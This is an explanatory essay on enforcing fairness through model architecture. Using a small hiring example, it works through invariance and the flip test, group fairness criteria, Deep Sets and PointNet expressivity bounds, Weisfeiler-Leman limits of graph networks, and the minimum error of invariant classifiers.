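# Fairness built into model architecture: what it costs in expressive power and what it guarantees

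## What does it mean to build fairness into a model's structure?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Developers can try to make the model's decisions fair by changing the examples, changing what the training rewards, or correcting the outputs afterwards. They can also change the model's architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that uses the weights, so that a particular difference between people cannot affect the result. This is a structural guarantee, meaning that it holds for every setting of the weights. However, the model can no longer compute anything that depends on that difference, even where the difference matters to the right answer.

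Take a company that wants a model to help it draw up a shortlist. For each applicant it holds an interview score from 1 to 5, a number of years of experience from 0 to 5, and a recorded sex. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a hiring network of exactly this size as their illustration, and its inputs allow 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 different applicants. The company could build its model in at least three ways:

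- A blind model receives the interview score and the years of experience, and no record of sex.
- A list model receives all the applications together and returns a score for each. An applicant's score is the same wherever the application lies in the pile.
- A filtered model receives a fuller application, perhaps the whole CV, and converts it into internal features from which a second stage computes the score. The developers train the first stage so that the features carry no information about sex.

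### Invariance, equivariance and the flip test

The blind model and the list model each have a set of permitted changes to the input. For the blind model, the change flips the recorded sex and leaves everything else alone. For the list model, the changes are all reorderings of the applications. A model f is invariant if its output stays the same after every permitted change g, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if its output changes in the same way as the input, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the change does nothing to the output.

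The list model is equivariant, meaning that if two applicants swap places in the pile, each keeps the same score. A model that returned a single answer about the whole pile, such as whether anyone in it merits an interview, would need to be invariant instead. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021) applies the idea to software agents that chase a target. If two pursuers swap positions, they also swap the directions they move in.

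An orbit is the set of all inputs that the permitted changes turn into one another. A woman with an interview score of 4 and two years of experience forms an orbit with the man who has the same score and experience, so the 60 possible applicants fall into 30 orbits of two. Three different applications can be listed in six orders, and those six lists form one orbit. An invariant model gives the same output for every input in an orbit.

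Sex is the protected attribute here, a characteristic that ought not to affect the decision. The flip test changes only the recorded protected attribute and checks that the output stays the same. In the network that Kim and colleagues use, a woman and a man with a score of 5 and five years of experience both receive a positive answer. With a score of 1 and five years, both receive a negative one. The network passes on both pairs because the two answers match, whether positive or negative. With a score of 1 and three years, the woman receives a positive answer and the man a negative one, and that one pair is enough to show that the network is not invariant.

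*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) turned the flip test into a measure, the fraction of inputs at which the flip changes the output. The tester does not need to know the correct decision, because the test only compares the two outputs. Testing a sample of inputs can find failures but cannot rule them out, and trying every input quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate bounds on the output over whole regions of inputs. In the hiring example, this method certifies the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5, then the 6 with a score of 3, for a total of 18 out of 30. A blind model does not need this calculation because it never receives the flipped field.

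The inputs that do reach the model may include a proxy, meaning one or more features from which someone could wholly or partly infer the protected attribute. Years of experience would be a weak proxy for sex if women in the applicant pool had on average taken longer career breaks. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving the attribute out, because other features so often encode it too. Proxies can also help researchers measure unfairness. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that researchers who have no record of the attribute infer it from other features to estimate how far a model's results differ between groups.

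### Fairness between groups

The flip test concerns one application at a time, while other definitions of fairness compare groups. Suppose the company's model has judged 100 women and 100 men, and the company later learns which were suitable for the job.

| | Suitable, shortlisted | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, shortlisted | Unsuitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
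| Men | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The model shortlists 50 of the 100 women and 35 of the 100 men, so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model shortlists. It shortlists 40 of 50 suitable women and 20 of 25 suitable men, which is 80% in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it shortlists. It shortlists 10 of 50 unsuitable women and 15 of 75 unsuitable men, which is 20% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds.

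Calibration by group requires that a given score mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. If we treat the decision as a score with two values, a shortlisted woman has an 80% chance of being suitable (40 of 50) and a shortlisted man has a 57% chance (20 of 35), so the model also fails this criterion. A mixed result is to be expected, since the criteria generally conflict when the groups differ in their share of suitable people.

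Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A company could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. And when the groups differ in their share of suitable applicants, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

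All these criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that anyone who knows how often each combination of decision, group and true outcome occurs can check them without knowing how the model works. The flip test instead concerns the function itself, including its outputs for people who never apply.

### How an architecture enforces a symmetry

The simplest technique is to drop an input, which no setting of the weights can then restore. When the required symmetry is that flipping recorded sex leaves the output unchanged, dropping that input excludes only rules that violate the symmetry, because any rule that passes the flip test on all 60 applicants depends only on interview scores and experience.

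Order needs a different treatment, since a list has to arrive in some order. One answer is to share weights. An ordinary neural-network layer that takes one number for each of three applicants multiplies those numbers by a 3 × 3 table of weights and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function σ. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that such a layer is equivariant to reordering if and only if the weights on the table's diagonal all equal one another and the remaining weights do too. Nine free weights shrink to two, λ and γ:

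output for applicant i = σ(λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

Each output depends on the applicant's own number and the total for the list. With λ = 1, γ = −1/3 and interview scores of 5, 3 and 1, the expression in the brackets equals 2, 0 and −2, which is each applicant's distance from the average. If the same applicants are listed in the order 1, 5, 3, the results are −2, 2 and 0, so each applicant keeps the same number. A stack of such layers is also equivariant, so a designer can make the network as deep as the task needs.

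A model that must give one answer for the whole list adds a pooling step, such as a sum, mean or maximum, whose result doesn't depend on the list's order. In Zaheer and colleagues' form, ρ(Σφ(x)), a network φ turns each application into features, Σ adds up the features, and a second network ρ turns the total into the answer. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) lists equivariant feature extraction and invariant pooling as the essential parts of a network for sets.

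A developer can also take an ordinary network and average its outputs over the orbit. For recorded sex this means scoring each applicant twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and reporting the mean. The woman's mean and the man's mean contain the same two terms, so they are equal. The general formula, for a set G of permitted changes, is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·f(g·x)

The method runs the model on every changed version of the input, undoes the change on each output, and averages the results. Zhou and colleagues give a one-line proof that the result is exactly equivariant, since one further change to the input only rearranges the terms of the sum. The method works on a network that someone else has already trained.

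Averaging may also make the model more accurate. If the correct answer and the distribution of the data both have the symmetry, averaging cannot raise the expected squared error, and it lowers the error if the original model broke the symmetry at all. An arbitrarily shuffled pile of applications meets this condition. Flipping recorded sex meets it only if women and men apply in equal numbers with the same distribution of scores and experience, in which case there are no proxies for sex. When there are proxies, the averaged model is still exactly invariant, but the accuracy guarantee no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in physics, where averaging brought no improvement on one set of fluid simulations whose starting conditions broke the symmetry of the underlying equations.

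The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since ten applications have 3,628,800 orderings. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) study averages over all orderings in *Janossy Pooling*, where they call the full calculation intractable and examine substitutes that require less computation. If the network inside the average reads only the first k items of each ordering, the number of terms for a list of n items falls to n!/(n − k)!, or 90 for pairs from a list of ten, but the average then captures only relations among k items. Developers can instead sample a few random orderings, but the symmetry is then only approximate.

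Sorting avoids the average. The model first puts every list into a standard order, for instance by interview score, and then applies any network to the sorted list, so all members of an orbit become the same input. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls mapping inputs to a standard form canonicalization. It shows that canonicalization also accounts for frame averaging, in which the model averages over a small part of the orbit chosen to suit the input. Murphy and colleagues warn that sorting by one quantity when the task depends on another can lead to poor predictions. Sorting by surname also makes the output independent of the pile's original order, but a hiring model that scores people near the top of the sorted list higher would then favour people whose surnames begin with A.

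### Encouraging a property without ensuring it

Training can also push a model towards a symmetry that its architecture does not enforce. The developer either adds a penalty to the training objective for each violation or trains on changed copies of the examples (data augmentation). Both methods trade the symmetry off against the other training objectives. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that augmentation minimizes the average error over the changed copies, and that the resulting function is in general not invariant. In its experiments on rotated images, the trained networks gave nearly the same output for every rotation of an image when the data resembled the training data. On unfamiliar data, the amount of variation between rotations differed much more from one training run to the next. Averaging over the four rotations made this variation zero by construction.

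It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that networks trained with a penalty came about as close to invariance as networks with shared weights, although the shared weights gave the highest accuracy. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that invariance learned from augmented data carried over mildly to unfamiliar data, and suggested a built-in symmetry as the safer choice where invariance is critical. These experiments used images, and a picture's rotation is much simpler than a person's sex. A penalty also has the advantage that the developer can adjust it. Grupen and colleagues found that agents trained with a penalty performed better as a team than agents with enforced equivariance, and produced fairer results than agents with no constraint.

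The filtered model belongs partly with the penalties. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of representation invariance. Marginal invariance means the internal features have the same distribution in every group, and class-conditional invariance means they have the same distribution across groups among people with the same true outcome. If a score depends only on the features, marginal invariance implies demographic parity and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. These implications follow from the model's structure, but the features become invariant through training, and their invariance is relative to a particular population. If the share of suitable applicants changes in one group, features whose overall distributions matched across groups may stop matching.

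"Invariance" therefore has two senses in this field. For the blind model, it means that two versions of one application get the same result, while for the filtered model it means that two groups of different people have the same distribution.

### Invariant to an attribute, yet correlated with it

A model can be invariant to an attribute while its outputs still correlate with that attribute. Suppose the blind model shortlists everyone with at least three years of experience, and that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women qualify. The model passes the flip test on all 200 applications, but it shortlists men at one and a half times the rate of women. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of loan software that considers only income and savings. If older people have more of both, the software lends to a larger share of them, though it never uses their age. Similarly, if stronger candidates tend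 to apply early and the pile is in order of arrival, a perfectly equivariant list model will give most of its high scores to applications near the top.

Invariance does yield independence when the remaining inputs, taken together, are statistically independent of the attribute, because anything a model computes from them is then independent of it too. This condition is hard to meet with real applicants.

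Equal rates also don't show that a model is invariant. Galhotra and colleagues imagine software that lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of another group who have the most savings. The rates match, but how the software treats an individual depends on race. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of statistical independences limits how often changing the attribute would change the outcome. For example, suppose half the women and half the men receive a positive decision. Sex may have made no difference to anyone. But the rates would be the same if half of all applicants would succeed only as women and the other half only as men, in which case sex determined every decision.

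Fawkes and Evans study counterfactual invariance, a stricter requirement than the flip test. The flip test changes only the field for sex and leaves years of experience alone. Under counterfactual invariance, the decision must be the same for the application the person would have had if they were of the other sex, including any differences in the fields that sex influences. A rule based on years of experience can therefore pass the flip test without being counterfactually invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions that meet the stricter requirement are those that use no input the attribute influences. If the attribute influences every input, the function must give everyone the same answer.

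The hiring example also shows roughly what a structural guarantee excludes. A yes-or-no rule assigns an answer to each of the 60 possible applicants, so there are 2⁶⁰ such rules. A blind model can compute only 2³⁰ of them, about one in a billion. Most of the excluded rules are useless, but some are worth having. For example, if the interviewers habitually marked women down by a point, a rule that added the point back would have to use the applicant's sex.

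Any design of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is which functions the architecture rules out, and how much accuracy the model loses without them. The second is what the guarantee covers when the model is used on real applicants, whose remaining features may reveal the attribute it was built to ignore.

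## Which functions can a network compute if it ignores order and identity labels?

An architecture's expressive power is the range of functions it can compute or approximate. A blind model that contains an ordinary network loses only the functions that depend on recorded sex. The loss is harder to determine for a network that ignores the order of a list or the identity numbers of the participants in a group. Such a network loses every function that depends on the order or the numbers. Many designs also lose some functions that respect this symmetry, because their layers combine information in a restricted way.

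### How many totals a list model needs

Zaheer and colleagues' model for lists, Deep Sets, has the form f(X) = ρ(Σφ(x)). The second network, ρ, receives only the totals of the features that φ produces. The model therefore gives the same answer for two different lists with the same totals, whatever ρ does.

Suppose one pair of applicants has interview scores of 1 and 4, and another has scores of 2 and 3. If the only feature is the score itself, both totals are 5 and the model cannot distinguish the pairs. If φ also supplies the square of the score, the totals are 5 and 17 for the first pair, and 5 and 13 for the second. The sum and the sum of squares are enough to identify any pair of numbers. Since (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, the product of the scores is (25 − 17)/2 = 4 for the first pair and (25 − 13)/2 = 6 for the second, and the sum and product of two numbers determine them both.

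For three applicants, the same two features are not enough. The scores 1, 4, 4 and the scores 2, 2, 5 both add up to 9, and their squares both add up to 33. The best score is 4 in the first list and 5 in the second, so a model with only these features cannot report it correctly for both. Including the sum of the cubes as a third feature distinguishes the lists, because it is 129 for the first and 141 for the second. In general, the sums of the first M powers determine a list of M numbers, apart from their order.

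With continuous φ and ρ, Deep Sets can represent or approximate every continuous order-independent function of M real numbers if and only if it has at least M summed features. The same number suffices for shorter lists. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) proved that no choice of fewer than M features is enough for exact representation, and Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to approximation in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*.

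The proof for exact representation uses the maximum. Suppose a model returns the largest number in every list of up to M numbers, and two lists have the same totals. The model gives both lists the same output, so their largest numbers are equal. Removing that number from each list lowers the totals by the same amount, so the shortened lists also have equal totals and equal largest numbers. Repeating this step shows that the two lists contain the same numbers, so different lists must have different totals. This requires at least M totals, because no continuous function can map M independent numbers to fewer than M without giving two inputs the same value.

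The maximum is much easier to approximate. With the single feature φ(x) = eᵃˣ and ρ(t) = ln(t)/a, the output exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(M)/a. At a = 10, the scores 1, 4, 4 give about 4.07 and 2, 2, 5 give about 5.00. But Wagstaff and colleagues constructed a function that is hard to approximate, which sorts the numbers from highest to lowest and then alternately adds and subtracts them. For three numbers this is the highest minus the middle plus the lowest, which is 1 for the scores 1, 4, 4 and 5 for 2, 2, 5. If Deep Sets has even one feature too few, its worst-case error on this function is no lower than that of a model that gives every list the same answer. A model that sorts its input first can compute the function with a single linear layer, so architectures with the same symmetry can differ greatly in which functions they compute easily.

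These results assume that the inputs can vary continuously. Interview scores take only five values, so one feature is enough in principle. With φ(x) = 10ˣ⁻¹, the scores 1, 4, 4 give a total of 2,001 and the scores 2, 2, 5 give 10,020. Each digit counts the applicants with a particular score, provided that fewer than ten share it. A similar code exists for any set of items that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it becomes impractical as the number of possible items grows. Wagstaff and colleagues considered greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels, of which there are 2 to the power 2¹⁹. A single total that recorded which of these images were in a list would need more digits than any computer could store.

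The choice of nonlinear function inside φ also matters. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) reports that suitable smooth nonlinear functions can give different lists different totals. Functions made of straight pieces, including the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can do so only for finite sets of possible inputs and certain irregular infinite ones. This is because, where φ is a straight line, raising one number and lowering another by the same amount leaves every total unchanged, as with 1, 4 and 2, 3.

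For n items with d numbers each, earlier work had shown that 2dn + 1 summed features suffice. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proves that at least d(n − 1) are necessary. For ten applicants, each with an interview score and a number of years treated as continuous quantities, the minimum is therefore between 18 and 41. If the designer fixes φ in advance and trains only ρ, the minimum is at least dn, which is 20 in this example.

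Sved and colleagues also studied models whose features describe small groups of items, such as all pairs of applicants. For groups of a fixed size k, the number of features needed still grows with the length of the list, at least in proportion to the kth root of d(n − k). The exact number is unknown.

*Advances in Set Function Learning* describes a much more pessimistic result, in which the number of features Deep Sets needs to approximate certain functions grows exponentially with the size of the input. This result can only hold under restrictions that the 2nd + 1 bound does not impose. That bound allows φ and ρ to be any continuous functions, however hard they are for a network of reasonable size to compute.

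### Separation power and universality

*On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of expressive power. One is separation power, the set of input pairs that an architecture's models separate. A family of models F separates inputs x and y if at least one model f in F has f(x) ≠ f(y). If no model in F separates them, we write x ~ y.

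Universality concerns approximation. A family F is universal for a class of continuous functions if, for every function g in the class, every closed and bounded region of inputs and every margin ε > 0, some model f in F satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The natural standard for a family of networks that ignore order is that it can approximate every continuous function that ignores order. Some architectures cannot meet this standard because they cannot separate, or give different outputs for, certain inputs that differ by more than their order. Pacini and colleagues therefore define a weaker standard, separation-constrained universality. A family meets it if it can approximate every continuous function that gives equal outputs for any two inputs the family cannot separate.

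Models can approximate a target function g arbitrarily well only if they can separate inputs on which g differs. If x ~ y, each model gives both inputs the same output c. The errors |g(x) − c| and |g(y) − c| add up to at least |g(x) − g(y)|, so one of them is at least half the difference between the two correct answers. For example, a model that cannot separate a list whose best score is 4 from one whose best score is 5 must get the best score wrong by at least half a point on one of them, however much training data it has. The same bound applies to any invariant model whose target depends on a difference the model ignores.

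Separation is not sufficient, however. Deep Sets models with one summed feature, where φ can be any continuous function, can together separate any two lists that are not reorderings of each other, which is all the symmetry allows. Some number occurs more often in one list than in the other, and a φ that responds only near that number separates them. But each individual model still fails to separate some of these pairs, which is why the family cannot approximate the alternating sum.

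One might expect unlimited width to close this gap. Pacini and colleagues showed that it does not always do so, using networks of PointNet layers, which take their name from a network for clouds of points in space. These are the weight-sharing layers from *Deep Sets* with an added constant. A shallow network has one hidden layer of this kind, in as many copies as the designer wants, and then adds up the results over the items. Its output always has the form

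F(X) = f(x₁, s) + f(x₂, s) + … + f(xₙ, s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

With enough copies, f can approximate any continuous function of two numbers. These networks can distinguish any two lists unless one is a reordering of the other, but they are not universal.

The lists 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4 illustrate the failure. Each adds up to 10, so s is the same in all three, and each item's contribution depends only on its own value. The lists 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 3, 3 together contain every number from 1 to 4 twice, and so do two copies of 1, 2, 3, 4. Whatever the weights, therefore,

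F(1, 1, 4, 4) + F(2, 2, 3, 3) = 2F(1, 2, 3, 4)

Now suppose the task is to multiply the four numbers. The correct answers are 16, 36 and 24, which make the left side 52 and the right side 48, so any shallow PointNet network has an error of at least 1 on at least one of the lists. Pacini and colleagues use derivatives to prove that these networks cannot approximate the product of n numbers for lists of four or more. They also prove that the networks are not universal for lists of three, although they can approximate the product of three numbers.

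Adding depth can enlarge the class of functions that a network with symmetric layers can approximate. In an ordinary network, extra depth can only reduce the number of units needed, because a single hidden layer with enough units and almost any nonlinear activation function can already approximate every continuous function.

A shallow symmetric network can still be universal if its hidden layer is large enough. In *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, Ravanbakhsh (2020) proved that one hidden layer suffices if it contains one unit for each permitted change, with this set of units copied as many times as the required accuracy demands. Each copy needs two units for flipping recorded sex, but reordering a list requires one unit for every possible order. Such a layer in effect averages an ordinary network over all permitted changes to the input, so it takes as much computation as the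 averaging method.

### Readout layers and depth

A less demanding remedy is to add a fully connected readout, an ordinary network that takes the pooled totals as its input. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* that this makes an invariant network universal, within the limits of its separation power. The totals don't depend on the order of the list, so the readout can combine them in any way without breaking the symmetry.

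The product of four numbers shows what the readout contributes. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the totals of the numbers, their squares, their cubes and their fourth powers, the product equals

(p₁⁴ − 6p₁²p₂ + 3p₂² + 8p₁p₃ − 6p₄)/24

A shallow PointNet network can compute every term except 3p₂². That term requires squaring p₂, the sum of the squares, but the network can only add up contributions that each depend on one item and on p₁. Deep Sets can compute the term if it has enough summed features, because its readout function ρ can then receive p₂ and square it.

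Networks that return a separate score for each applicant need a finer notion of separation. Suppose every layer processes each applicant's number alone, with the same weights for everyone. One such network returns each number unchanged, so this family of networks separates any two different lists. But no network in the family can compute each applicant's distance from the average, however many layers it has, because no information passes between applicants.

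The problem appears when we look at one output at a time. In the lists 4, 1, 1 and 4, 5, 5, the applicant in first position has a score of 4. That score is 2 above the average in the first list and about 0.67 below it in the second, but every network in this family gives the applicant the same result in both. Pacini and colleagues therefore define entry-wise separation. For each output position i, they record the pairs of inputs for which every network in the family gives the same ith output. No network in the family can compute a function whose ith output differs on such a pair, even if the family separates the two inputs at another position.

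This criterion is the relevant one for a model that scores competing applicants, because such a model might distinguish any two different pools of applicants and still be unable to score one applicant relative to the others.

With the finer definition, the theorem extends to equivariant networks. Repeating the output layer stops increasing entry-wise separation power at some finite depth. Pacini and colleagues prove that one more layer then lets the network approximate every continuous equivariant function within the network's entry-wise separation limits, provided the repeated layer can pass its input through unchanged. Ending the network with a layer that processes each item separately has the same effect without the extra depth. For lists of numbers, three PointNet layers are enough to approximate every continuous equivariant function, as earlier work had found.

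The theorems prove that suitable weights exist if the network has enough units. They don't show how many units or training examples a particular accuracy requires, or whether training will find the weights. Pacini and colleagues list all three as open problems. Wagstaff and colleagues warn against using exactly M summed features, since a network with more of them may be easier to train.

Separation theorems also consider two inputs separated if their outputs differ at all, but a later stage of the model may be unable to use a difference in the tenth decimal place. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, studies networks that keep the distance between two outputs within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. One of these networks was especially good at tasks that require carrying information a long way across a graph, and on two of those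 tasks it remained fully accurate at every distance tested.

Most of these results also concern lists up to a fixed length. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) requires one model to work for inputs of every size. It finds that the standard architectures it examines for sets, graphs and point clouds are either discontinuous or not universal in this setting, but that small modifications or new designs can achieve both continuity and universality.

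### Six participants in a ring or in two triangles

Many systems must account for connections between participants, such as which software agents exchange messages. A graph represents the participants as nodes and the connections as edges. A developer has to number the nodes to store the graph, but the numbering is arbitrary. A network that ignores the numbering gives invariant outputs for the whole graph and equivariant outputs for individual nodes.

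The usual design is message passing, which *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes as a sequence of rounds. Each node starts with its own features. In every round, it collects its neighbours' current features, combines them in a way that ignores their order, and uses the result to update its own. After T rounds, a node's features can reflect anything within T steps of it. To answer a question about the whole graph, the network pools all the nodes' final features.

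Six identical agents, each connected to two others, can form either a single ring or two separate triangles. Suppose every agent starts with the value 1 and, in each round, adds its neighbours' values to its own. In both graphs, every agent has the value 3 after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three, for a total of 162. A network with different weights would produce different numbers, but they would still match between the two graphs, because every agent starts with the same value and, in each round, receives two copies of its own current value.

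Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, use a version of this example with three types of agent, B, C and D, and two agents of each type. Each triangle contains one agent of each type, and the ring runs B, C, D, B, C, D. In both graphs, every agent has one neighbor of each of the other two types, so message passing still cannot distinguish the graphs.

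The two graphs differ in several ways that could matter to a decision:

| | Ring of six | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1 | 2 |
| Length of the shortest cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Length of the longest cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Number of cycles | 1 | 2 |
| Groups of three in which everyone is connected | 0 | 2 |
| Can every agent reach every other? | Yes | No |

No message-passing network whose nodes all start with the same features can give a correct answer to any of these questions for both graphs.

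### The Weisfeiler-Leman limit

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, also called colour refinement, is an older procedure for comparing two graphs that describes this limit exactly. It starts by giving every node the same colour, or a colour that reflects its features. In each round, it recolours the nodes so that two nodes get the same new colour if and only if they had the same colour before and the same number of neighbours of each colour. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. The procedure stops when a round produces no additional colours.

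For example, the test distinguishes a chain of four nodes from a star of four nodes after one round, because their colours differ. In the chain, two nodes have one neighbour and two have two. In the star, three nodes have one neighbour and the centre has three. In the ring of six and the two triangles, every node has two neighbours of the same colour, so the test stops without finding a difference.

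Jegelka sets out the theorem that if a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, the Weisfeiler-Leman test also distinguishes them. This holds because a node's colour records every difference that messages could have carried to it. Conversely, a message-passing network can match the test if its functions for collecting, updating and pooling never give two different collections the same result. The width bound for Deep Sets also applies here, because a node's neighbours form an unordered list. With continuous features, the network needs at least as many summed features as the largest number of neighbours of any node.

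*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) proves a corresponding limit for graphs whose nodes and edges have attributes, using a version of the test that colours pairs of nodes.

According to Jegelka, the test distinguishes any two different trees, and the chance that it fails on randomly drawn graphs approaches zero as the graphs grow. But it cannot distinguish two regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, if both graphs have the same size and the same number of neighbours per node, and the nodes have no distinguishing features.

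Message passing therefore cannot, in general, perform several useful tasks. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) gives the example of counting the separate parts of a graph whose nodes have no features. Garg and colleagues prove that message passing cannot determine the length of the shortest or longest cycle, the greatest distance between two nodes, the number of cycles, or whether the graph contains a fully connected group of a given size. Jegelka adds that it cannot count most patterns of three or more connected nodes, though it can count stars. These limits matter for predicting molecular properties, where chemists look for particular groups of atoms.

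Giving the network some additional local information helps only partly. Garg and colleagues show that if each node numbers its own connections, the network can distinguish the ring from the triangles under one numbering but not another. They also show that a network designed for molecules, which uses the distances and angles between connected atoms, still cannot determine the length of the shortest cycle or the number of cycles.

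### Losses from the symmetry and losses from the architecture

A network can ignore identity numbers and still tell the ring from the triangles. No renumbering turns one graph into the other, so they belong to different orbits, and an invariant function can give them different outputs. Sverdlov makes the general point that the symmetry determines which inputs a model must treat alike, but the architecture may make it treat other inputs alike too.

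A designer can therefore classify a failure to distinguish two inputs by checking whether they belong to the same orbit. If they do, any model that distinguishes them loses the guarantee. Otherwise, another architecture can distinguish them and keep the full guarantee.

For the six agents, one such architecture removes each node in turn and runs message passing on what is left. Removing any node leaves a chain of five from the ring, but a triangle and a connected pair from the two triangles. Message passing distinguishes these after two rounds, because the neighbour of an end node in the chain has two neighbours, while each node in the pair has a neighbour with only one. If the network pools its results over all six removals, renumbering the agents still doesn't change the output. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists running a network on many parts of a graph among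 the practical ways to raise expressive power. Another is to give the nodes random or positional labels, although with random labels the symmetry holds only on average or with high probability.

A more systematic approach colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. The resulting tests form a hierarchy, with larger values of k giving more powerful tests that need more computing resources. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the memory required is proportional to nᵏ for a graph of n nodes. For example, a graph of 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered groups of three.

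*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) proves that even this hierarchy cannot, in general, separate satisfiable from unsatisfiable logical formulas, though it can do so for random formulas and for those whose graphs can be drawn without crossing lines. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values for its variables makes it true. Renumbering the variables does not change the answer, so the symmetry permits a network to compute it. Averaging an ordinary network's output over every numbering would remove the loss of expressive power that comes from the architecture rather than the symmetry, but this is practical only for the smallest graphs.

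The choice of pooling function can also limit what a network can compute. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* notes that pooling by a mean or a maximum discards information about how often each item occurs, whereas a sum can preserve it. For example, the scores 1, 4 and the scores 1, 1, 4, 4 have the same mean, and any feature computed from each score separately also has the same mean across both lists. A hiring model that pools only by means therefore cannot tell two applicants from four in this case. Replacing the mean with a sum lets the model distinguish them, and its output still does not depend on the order of the applicants.

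How much the architecture's limits matter depends on the data. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) examined common graph benchmarks. In six of them, one round of colour refinement distinguished every pair of distinct instances. In the others, three rounds distinguished all or almost all such pairs. On such data, a more powerful architecture can separate few additional pairs. Separating more pairs also does not guarantee better predictions. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* cites an analysis in which greater expressive power helped a network on new data only when it also increased the margin between the classes.

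*Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains why the limit seldom matters in its field. The nodes are objects with masses, positions and velocities, and two of them rarely have the same values, so their colours differ from the start. Six agents with different histories, or six applicants with detailed CVs, would be equally easy to tell apart. The architecture itself then removes little expressive power, but the network can also use the features to recognise a participant without receiving their identity number.

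## How much accuracy is lost when the answer depends on what the model ignores?

A model that ignores a difference loses no accuracy if the correct answer never depends on it. If the answer does depend on it, some error remains no matter how much data the developers collect or how large they make the network. This minimum error depends on how much the correct answers vary within each orbit and how often each member of the orbit occurs.

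### The floor for an invariant model

An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit. If the members have different correct labels, the classifier is wrong about some of them, and its best choice is the label that is correct for the largest share of the people or things in the orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, call the probability of the remaining members the orbit's total dissent. If an input z in orbit O occurs with probability p(z) and has the correct label f(z), the total dissent is

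k(O) = the smallest value, over all labels y, of Σ p(z) for the inputs z in O with f(z) ≠ y

They prove that the error rate of any invariant classifier is at least the sum of k(O) over all the orbits.

Their smallest example has four inputs in two orbits, and it can be restated in terms of hiring. Suppose 30% of applicants are women with an interview score of 4 and two years of experience, and 40% are men with the same record. Suppose also that the correct decision is yes for these women and no for these men. The remaining 30% are women and men with a score of 1, who should all be rejected. A blind classifier makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone, which is wrong only for the women with a score of 4, so its 30% error comes entirely from the first orbit.

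A model that predicts the majority label in every orbit has an error rate exactly equal to the lower bound, so nobody can prove a higher bound from the symmetry alone.

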